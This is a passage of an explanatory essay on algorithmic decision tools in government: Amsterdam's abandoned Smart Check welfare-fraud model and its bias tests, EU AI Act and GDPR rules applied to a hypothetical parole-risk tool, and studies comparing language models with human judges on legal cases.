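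The government did not appeal. It told the lower house of parliament in a letter that this was partly because SyRI had not proved effective (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The public record of SyRI's results is sparse and inconsistent. In a written exchange with a state secretary, a member of parliament asked whether investigators had found no violation in 62 of 113 risk reports from a project in Capelle aan den IJssel (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018), which would mean that 45% of the reports were right. But the government later said that, as far as it could trace, no investigations had followed from SyRI's reports there (Tweede Kamer, 2020). It also could not explain why the draft and final versions of a report on the project gave different numbers of investigations.

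### Why Amsterdam tried

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and may refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. According to the city's figures, investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. Wrongly approving an application can also harm the applicant, because the city may later demand the money back.

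Amsterdam's officials wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, cites a projection in a city document that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection. Officials also knew that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles, a scandal that led the cabinet to resign in 2021.

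Amsterdam was unusually open with reporters, immediately handing over its code and documents when they requested them in 2023. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, the city ran them on the records, and the reporters received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes this method. The reporters had to trust the city's staff, who could not reproduce all of their own earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings.

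### What the model learned to predict

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from cases that caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people. The city also admitted that staff had to use their own judgment when applying the label. If they had been harsher on one group, the model would learn to be harsher on that group too.

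The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where an employee checked whether it needed investigating. A second employee carried out any investigation, and a third decided on the benefit.

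### Bias in the first model

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The table converts the percentages Lighthouse Reports published for the first model into numbers of people.

| Of every 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
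| Did not need investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model had a much higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so which group it treated worse depended on the measure. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed over COMPAS in much the same way.

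Amsterdam instead chose to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because wrongful investigations do harm and the city wanted to spread that harm evenly. This is a sensible aim, but it protects groups better than it protects honest individuals. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in both groups, it would have met the city's standard, yet 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigation would still have faced one, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

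The first model failed the city's own test. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased the other way, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. All these comparisons treat an investigator's opinion as the truth about whether an application deserved attention. If investigators cleared Dutch applicants more readily than others, flags on Dutch applicants would look wrong more often than they were.

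### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data, which means that they made some past cases count for more than others when the model learned. A simple version works as follows. Suppose that the data hold 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and that staff found 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western applications investigation-worthy. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 250. The developer divides the expected number by the actual one:

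- Western and investigation-worthy: 250/200 = 1.25
- non-Western and investigation-worthy: 250/300 = 0.83
- Western and not investigation-worthy: 250/300 = 0.83
- non-Western and not investigation-worthy: 250/200 = 1.25

With these weights, investigation-worthy cases make up half of each group's total weight, so an input that reveals only a person's nationality is of little use to the model. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four groups in the same directions.

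Reweighting removes the whole difference between the groups, whatever caused it. This would correct for any unfairness by staff towards non-Western applicants, but if those applicants had really made more mistakes on their forms, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, it would train the model on a false pattern. The city could not tell from the labels which was the case, because its own staff had assigned them.

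Reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same chance of a wrongful flag. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But reweighting did not reduce the gap between men and women, and it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city did not notice because it had not checked for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that treated migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such unfairness is harder to detect in smaller groups.

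Amsterdam wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on the tool, that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still includes both statements and lists the tool as "Out of use".

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to be justified. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

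The city's account of the detection results is more favourable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. Both accounts compare the model with caseworkers' past performance, because nobody was selecting cases by hand alongside it during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' account seems more reliable because it is more detailed and rests on tests run on the pilot data, but neither comparison is as good as the randomised one in Dane County.

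The extra flags probably have a simple cause. The model learned from data in which about half of the cases were investigation-worthy, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose that only 7% of them needed investigating. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. To correct for the lower base rate, multiply by the odds of 7%:

1.27 × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096

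Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so that would have been the chance that an applicant at the cut-off needed an investigation, not 56%, if the training cases differed from ordinary applications only in how many needed one. For a real chance of 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have solved the excess flags but would not explain the reversed bias.

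Some of that reversal could be due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or 22% more, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from those on whom the city had tested its correction, and a correction that balances errors in one population can overshoot in another. The evidence is too weak to show whether the reweighted model was unfair to women or Dutch nationals. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

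### The decision to stop

De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023, arguing that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". De Koning and others had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. In April 2024 the council backed the decision. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

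Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same two groups that the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Ending the pilot did not obviously protect anyone from bias. It kept the city from formally adopting a biased model before understanding the bias, but the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on bias among its staff. The city could still find out how many mistakes each method misses by investigating a small random sample of applications, regardless of whether caseworkers or the model had flagged them. Neither the old records nor the pilot could show this.

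### The claimants' objection

Long before the pilot, people whom Smart Check would score had asked the city to drop it through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the project to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

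Among other complaints, it considered the model's use of year of birth discriminatory. The developers removed age and cut the number of inputs. Improving the model can address this complaint, at least partly.

The council also considered the scoring disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Of every 1,000 people whose data the model processed, about 970 would be honest. Even a perfect model would have to process all 1,000, but it would spare the 970 a pointless investigation, which is the more painful intrusion. The city could also reply that a caseworker already read each file, and that 15 facts from an application and the population register are far less than SyRI's 17 categories of data. On privacy alone, then, the case for a model that actually reduced investigations would be fairly good.

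But the 3% figure covers only fraud, while the model was meant to flag any application that needed investigating, including those with honest mistakes. The city could justify the model by pointing to the larger number of mistakes, but it would then need to explain why people who fill in a form wrongly should face investigators with the power to enter their homes, and more accurate predictions would not explain that.

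The council's remaining complaint was that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. The city later disclosed much about how the model worked, but not about the decision whether to have one. Elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development, and Councillor Elisabeth IJmker said that they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. This complaint would have remained even if the model had passed every test, including the one on 1,600 applications.

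A study reported in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. Claimants who reject a fairer model may end up with a less fair caseworker, but the objection in Amsterdam did not depend on faith in caseworkers. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, about discrimination in the existing system, she agreed that it existed and said the members had always pointed it out. The members wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that would look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

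No court ruled on Smart Check. It would probably have fared better than SyRI under Article 8, since the city had published the kinds of data it used, limited them and let outsiders test the model. EU law imposes further duties on public bodies, however, and legal approval would not have settled whether Amsterdam should score its claimants. The Participation Council can no longer argue the point, because in February 2024 the city repealed the rules that had established it. The city said that the participation system was not working properly and that a new one would follow (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

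## EU law: separate rules on accuracy, use and review

The court in The Hague that ended SyRI weighed the system's secrecy, intrusiveness and benefits together, under one article on private life. EU law now puts such questions in separate provisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI and allows others, which it classes as high-risk, only if the people who build and use the systems meet duties on data, accuracy and human oversight. Data protection law has its own rules on fully automated decisions.

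An imaginary prison service wants to show its parole board an estimate of each prisoner's chance of reoffending. Its software uses convictions, conduct in prison, age, schooling and debts, and has an AUC of 0.70. In this example, 300 of every 1,000 prisoners would reoffend, and the software labels the 300 with the highest scores high-risk. If reoffenders' and non-reoffenders' scores follow bell curves of the same width, about 146 of those labels would be correct and 154 wrong. With an AUC of 0.80, 179 would be correct and 121 wrong. That would mean 33 fewer people wrongly labelled high-risk, but it would settle few of the legal questions about the tool.

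### The ban on predicting crime from a profile alone

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour, finances or reliability. The traits include nationality, number of children, debts and type of car. The ban applies however accurate the tool is, because it rests on the principle that officials should judge people by what they have actually done. A tool that predicted crime from these traits alone would be illegal even with an AUC of 0.95.

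The word "solely" limits the ban. A prisoner's convictions are personal data, so software that scored people on convictions alone would still be profiling them. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, that a prediction no longer rests solely on profiling if it also draws on other elements that are "real, substantial and meaningful". The clearest case is in the Act itself, which exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

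In the Commission's examples, police may not predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. A system that scores children's risk of offending by the risk scores of their siblings and friends is also likely to be illegal. But a judge at a pre-trial detention hearing may use a tool trained on criminal histories, age group, income and employment status. A prison may also use AI in deciding on early release if its profile of the prisoner only supports a human assessment of past offences and behaviour relevant to rehabilitation.

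This is a generous reading of the exception, which covers a person's "involvement" in a crime. A parole applicant's involvement in a past crime is undisputed, and the board is assessing the risk of a future one. But the Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" by profiling, so the legislature evidently expected some of these tools to be legal.

The imaginary parole tool is therefore probably legal under Article 5 if the board studies each prisoner's file and treats the score as one piece of information. It may not be if the board simply adopts the score. To find out which the board does, a regulator would need to know what it reads, how long it spends on each case and how often it departs from the score, none of which can be learned from the AUC.

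The ban doesn't cover several other kinds of prediction. Police may forecast where burglaries will happen, as long as they don't use the forecast to profile residents. Banks and shops may profile customers to protect their own money, unless they are doing police work or carrying out a legal duty to look for crimes. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about companies or administrative offences. The Commission would normally treat a tax authority's tool as banned if it used double nationality and number of children to scan all tax returns for potential crimes. A tool that looked for tax irregularities in an administrative investigation would not be banned under this rule, even if the investigation happened to turn up evidence of crime.

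### The duties for high-risk uses

The high-risk list includes hiring, benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance and much of law enforcement. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that a developer may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The developer can't exempt a system that profiles people, so the parole tool would always be high-risk.

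Article 10 requires the records used to build and test the tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting in which officials will use the tool, which is close to what Jeffrey Ewert asked of Canada's prison service. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, such as counting a new arrest as a new crime. They must also look for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. Since testing for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, the amended Act lets them process such data for this purpose if no alternative would work, but they must delete it afterwards.

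The Act doesn't specify which measure of bias applies. Zehlike and colleagues argue that European courts usually balance conflicting interests so that each is partly satisfied, and that a developer should likewise not pick one fairness measure and ignore the rest. They built an algorithm that makes this compromise explicit by adjusting scores to a mixture of measures, which someone still has to choose.

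Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the developer must state in the instructions for use how accurate the tool is and how this was measured. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups. A better AUC directly helps a tool meet the accuracy requirement, although no provision sets a minimum.

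Article 14 requires tools to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override them. A tool can be accurate without meeting these requirements. Sargeant and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct. They point out that laws that depend on human review may be inadequate if that review fails.

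Article 27 requires some bodies that use a system to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. It covers public authorities, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who will be affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints, then notify the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. A private employer with a hiring tool doesn't have to do this. For the parole tool, fewer false labels would reduce one of the harms in the assessment but would not show that prisoners have a workable way to complain.

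Full compliance does not guarantee that a tool can stay in use. If a regulator finds that a compliant system still endangers fundamental rights, Article 82 obliges the regulator to require measures to remove the danger.

### Decisions made by a score

Recital 63, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. A parole board would still need a legal basis for using the score and would have to comply with data protection law.

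Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

A case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, concerned who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to provide information about the score and delete data the applicant considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

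In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the agency would have owed applicants no explanation because it decided nothing, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

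The judges did not consider how well SCHUFA's scores predicted repayment when deciding whether Article 22 applied. Lenders have more reason to follow a more accurate score, so accuracy could make the article more likely to apply. Accuracy matters to the safeguards that a law must include if it authorises automated decisions. The judges said these include sound statistical procedures and steps to minimise errors.

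The Court returned to credit scores in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract. It held that Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had produced the assessment, must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but the company might meet this duty by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the score would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

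If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Eric Loomis had no such remedy when he challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin. But the right to an explanation doesn't ensure that a score is accurate, because a company can clearly explain an inaccurate one.

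The GDPR would not govern the parole tool, because a separate EU directive covers data processing by police and prisons. Article 11 of that directive similarly prohibits adverse decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A prisoner's lawyer could argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that a score the board nearly always follows is itself the decision. The argument seems strong, but it would extend a ruling on the GDPR to the directive.

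### The parole tool, question by question

| Question | Evidence needed | Would an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.70 change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ban apply? (Article 5) | What the board knows about each prisoner apart from the score, and how it uses the score | No |
| Are the data suitable? (Article 10) | Where the records come from, whom they leave out and what they count as reoffending | No, and poor data could make the AUC itself misleading |
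| Is the tool accurate enough? (Article 15) | Tests on this country's prisoners, including calibration and error rates by group | Quite possibly |
| Can the board oversee it? (Article 14) | Training, time per case, and whether members notice scores that are deliberately wrong | No, and it might make them more deferential |
| What does it do to prisoners' rights? (Article 27) | Who would stay in prison longer, and how they could complain | Partly, through fewer false labels |
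| Is the score the real decision? (Article 11 of the directive) | How often the board refuses parole after a high score | No |
| Does national law allow the board to use it? | The parole statute and any rules on criminal records | No, unless the statute requires validation |
| Can a refused prisoner get an explanation? (Article 86) | A clear account of the score's role in this prisoner's case | No, and a more complicated model might be harder to explain |

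Two of these questions depend heavily on how often the board departs from the score. Suppose the board refuses parole to 290 of the 300 prisoners with a high-risk label. It may have had good reasons of its own in most of those cases, so the refusal rate alone would not prove that the decisions were automated. A better test would compare the board's decisions with and without the score, as researchers did in Dane County. If the refusal rate were nearly the same, the score would have had little effect on the decisions. If the rate were much higher with the score, the prison service would have more trouble showing that the board merely takes the score into account.

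### What applies in December 2026

The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's guidelines on it are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings already bind credit agencies.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved their start date for hiring, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, start on 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on that right yet.

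Systems already in use have longer to comply. A credit-scoring model that a bank puts into service before December 2027 will come under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The parole board could therefore adopt its software next year and use it for more than three years before anyone had to show, under the Act, that it was accurate.

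Older law can still apply to such a tool, as a Dutch case shows. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an investigation found that the tool relied on outdated data, breached privacy law, risked discrimination and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. That error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a misjudgement, because a good tool that makes yes-or-no predictions may well be wrong that often. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it. The European Commission had cited a Dutch validation study of OxRec in its guidelines as an example of the opportunities such systems offer the police and other authorities.

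### Criticism of the Act

One criticism is that the ban is too narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, calls the ban's conditions a high threshold and notes that the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. A security service could use a profile that would be illegal for the police. The Act also covers only AI, so a checklist like the Public Safety Assessment, whose points staff could add up by hand, might fall outside it.

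The list of high-risk uses does not include forecasts of where crime will happen, so the think tank is too reassuring when it suggests that a system that escapes the ban will be classed as high-risk. The ban's narrow scope is still defensible for parole and bail, because a wider ban would leave those decisions to unaided judgment, which may be less accurate and is harder to inspect. The case for scoring a person with no criminal record is much weaker, and the ban protects that person best.

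The line between banned and high-risk systems is also unclear. The German news site heise online's *AI Act in practice* attributes the uncertainty to undefined legal terms and open wording. As the tax example shows, much the same scan of tax returns could be banned or fall outside the ban, depending on whether it looks for crimes or irregularities.

Another criticism is that companies largely assess themselves. The developer decides whether a listed system poses a significant risk, judges whether the remaining dangers are acceptable and, for most high-risk uses, certifies its own compliance. Regulators can reverse a wrong classification and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but they must first detect the error. The Act requires developers to register and document exempted systems, which should help them do so. Public authorities also write their own rights assessments,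 and Article 27 does not require them to wait for approval, so it would not supply the independent review that SyRI lacked.

The accuracy duty is vague as well. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the Act sets no figure and does not require a comparison with a simple guess. A developer could truthfully declare that a parole tool is right about most prisoners without mentioning that guessing that nobody will reoffend would be right almost as often, as it would for Catalonia's RisCanvi. A better remedy would be to require every developer to report the accuracy of such a guess, along with the tool's calibration and the number of people wrongly labelled at the threshold officials will use. A fixed minimum would not work well, because a score that is good enough for offering a prisoner extra help may be far too low for keeping that prisoner locked up.

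## Language models compared with human judges

Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write text of their own, are a harder test of the idea that the law restricts algorithmic tools only because they make mistakes. The imaginary parole tool would often be wrong, but in one experiment OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the governing law in all 200 of its rulings. Sixty-one US federal judges who had decided the same case followed it about half the time.

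### The car accident

The law professors Klerman and Spamann wrote a case for judges to decide, and Posner and Saran (2026) later gave the same case materials to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*. In the case, a driver crashes and badly injures a friend, whose pain, scarring and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska does not. The accident happens in one of these states, and both friends live in the other. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

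The answer depends on where the court sits. In Wyoming, the judge must apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived. They also made either the victim or the driver more likeable, which has no bearing on the legal question, for example by changing someone's job from drug dealer to paramedic. Each judge decided one of the eight resulting versions within 50 minutes, and GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

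| Court | Judges who applied the cap when the law required it | Judges who refused the cap when the law ruled it out | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 3 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| South Dakota (standard) | 6 of 23 | 16 of 25 | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| Both | 9 of 28 (32%) | 23 of 33 (70%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |

The judges applied the cap in 32% of the cases where the law required it and 30% of those where the law ruled it out, so overall the law hardly affected the result. A judge who always chose Nebraska law would have been right in 33 of the 61 cases, one more than the judges got right. Posner and Saran suspect that many of the judges thought the cap unjust, although the sample is too small to prove it. Sympathy made no visible difference, as the judges applied the cap in 10 of 30 cases with a likeable driver and 9 of 31 with a likeable victim.

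Many of the mistakes were more basic. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the unexpected answer, 14 reasoned that the friends lived in different states because the driver had moved away after the accident. The legal test depends on where they lived when the accident happened.

### The war-crimes appeal

Sympathy did matter in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, who gave 31 federal judges an appeal based on a real trial at the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal. A military chief had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether guilt required that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Each judge received one of two real precedents, which pointed in opposite directions, and one of two invented defendants, either a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

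*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The published figures imply that, when the precedent supported conviction, the judges upheld the unrepentant man's conviction every time and the remorseful man's only 40% of the time. GPT-4o upheld them 96% and 100% of the time, respectively. It also upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent favoured the defendant, so it wasn't following precedent mechanically. This was not necessarily an error, because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding.

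Posner and Saran also ran both cases on other models.

| Who decided | Car accident: followed the law | War crimes: followed precedent | War crimes: affected by sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges (a different group for each case) | 52% | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Yes | At one of two settings, against the likeable man |
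| GPT-4o | 90% | Yes | No |
| o4-mini | 79% | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | At one of two settings | At one of two settings |

GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state in every case. It got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, so its overall accuracy was no better than chance.

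The two best models scored 100% on the car accident case, so it can no longer be used to tell whether a newer model is better. It also varies only a few facts. Chen, Cai and colleagues (*Which Changes Matter?*, 2026) tested models on Chinese criminal cases with a much wider range of changes, including the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth, the wording of the facts and irrelevant expert opinions. They found that existing models often responded to changes that should not matter and confused similar offences. They also presented their own system that reduces these errors, so they had some interest in finding them.

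Their test has two parts, because a judge should ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. A model that convicted everybody would pass only the first part. Posner and Saran also test for both, and GPT-5 passed both, but only for one legal question.

### Correct by what standard?

A score of 100% means little until someone has decided what counts as a right answer. Wyoming's rule makes this easy because it allows only one answer once the judge knows where the accident happened.

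South Dakota's standard is harder, and the score there depends on an expert's reading of the law. Posner and Saran doubt Klerman and Spamann's reading, because the legal materials allow exceptions to the law of the shared home state. One judge chose Kansas partly because the friends had rented the car there and the victim had received treatment there. If a South Dakota judge could apply either state's law, then only the three mistakes in Wyoming were clear errors, and the judges were right in 58 of 61 cases (95%). If the 14 judges who looked at the wrong date still count as wrong, the figure is about 72%. GPT-5 scores 100% on any of these readings, so the choice of reading affects only the size of its lead over the judges.

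*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) argues that legal tasks requiring judgment are generally the hardest to evaluate, although automating them would change the profession most. A tool that sorts requests for legal advice by area of law is easy to test because the task has a fairly clear right answer.

The remaining option is to score a model against what courts decided. This tests prediction, and it can rank a program that ignores the law above a model that follows it. In the car accident case, 42 of the 61 judges chose Nebraska, so a program that always answered "Nebraska" would match 69% of their rulings, while GPT-5's legally perfect answers would match only 52%.

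A language model that applies the law well may still predict judges' votes poorly. Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o how 25 federal judges would vote in the war-crimes appeal, and it predicted 17 or 18 votes for conviction (68% or 72%) in every version of the case. The real judges' support for conviction ranged from 40% to 100% across the versions.

Predicting a ruling helps a lawyer advise a client whether to settle, and a good forecast should account for the judge's prejudices. But a judge can't give the same forecast as a reason for the ruling. If courts usually convict unlikeable defendants, that helps predict the next verdict but doesn't justify convicting anyone. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related objection to using language models to interpret legal texts. It argues that legitimate interpretation takes more than producing text, which any human or computer can do, and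 that the models' supporters have no plausible account of what else it takes.

### What a perfect score leaves out

The most direct obstacle to using a language model as a judge is legal authority. Under the US Constitution, the president appoints federal judges with the Senate's consent, and they keep their posts during good behaviour. A model does not hold that office, however well it decides cases. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people have a right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. A parliament could try to establish a machine as a tribunal by law, but people could still dispute whether it was one.

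Judges must also usually explain their decisions. GPT-5's written reasons were clear and accurate in every case, so it could formally meet this duty. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner objected that nobody knows whether a model's stated reasons produced its decision. This is true of people too. No judge in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it evidently affected their votes. An appeal court reviews judges' written reasons, not their private motives, and it could review a model's reasons in the same way.

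Using one model in every court would also make mistakes harder to correct on appeal. Posner and Saran acknowledge that GPT-5's 200 rulings are repeated answers from a single system, not the views of 200 judges. Human judges make different mistakes, so some will get a question right and a higher court can choose between their answers. If every court in Wyoming had used GPT-4.1, they would all have got this question wrong in the same way, and a higher court using the same model would have confirmed the mistake.

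Accountability depends on whether people can challenge and replace the decision-maker. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a judge they could not influence through appointments. Posner said in the lecture that when a case could go either way, a human should flip the coin "so we can argue about it". A vendor's update could also change how every court using its model decides cases, without a vote or a public hearing.

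Judges can also use discretion to soften a harsh rule. GPT-5 applied the Kansas cap whenever the law called for it, which left a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. Some judges in Klerman and Spamann's experiment, run in 2017 and 2018, avoided the cap and lost marks for refusing to apply it. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial.

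This is a good argument for letting somebody depart from a rule, but not for how most of these judges seem to have done it. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public policy exception, which the losing side could have challenged on appeal. None of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap mentioned it, so if the cap was their real reason, the driver had no chance to respond to it.

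In an American criminal case about a dog left in a car, a judge compared a chatbot's answers to decide whether it was beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was common knowledge. The University of Melbourne paper *Chatbot of the Common People* argues that this is more troubling than asking a chatbot what a word ordinarily means, because the standard of proof expresses the presumption of innocence, which rests on a balance of moral questions.

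### The case for the machine

These arguments do not show that human judges do the job well. In the South Dakota version, two people with identical cases could get opposite results depending on which judge they got, often because of a mistake about a date. In the war-crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their own ruling, while GPT-4o never did. Treating like cases alike is a basic aim of law, and on this evidence GPT-5 came much closer to it than the judges did. Older models would not have done so reliably, since research that Posner and Saran cite found that some of them changed their answer to the same legal question up to half the time.

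Language models are also fast and cheap, which matters to anyone who would be harmed by waiting years for a ruling. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and "very cheap".

Posner and Saran answer that law students, when given the war-crimes appeal, decided it much as GPT-4o did. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they conclude, GPT-4o is a worse judge. This is too quick. Students lack experience in running a trial or weighing a witness, but the experiment tested neither. It tested whether a defendant's likeability affects the answer to a legal question, and it is hard to see why the students' indifference to it was a fault. (Posner and Saran do note one possible defence of the judges, that remorse might bear on what the defendant had intended.)

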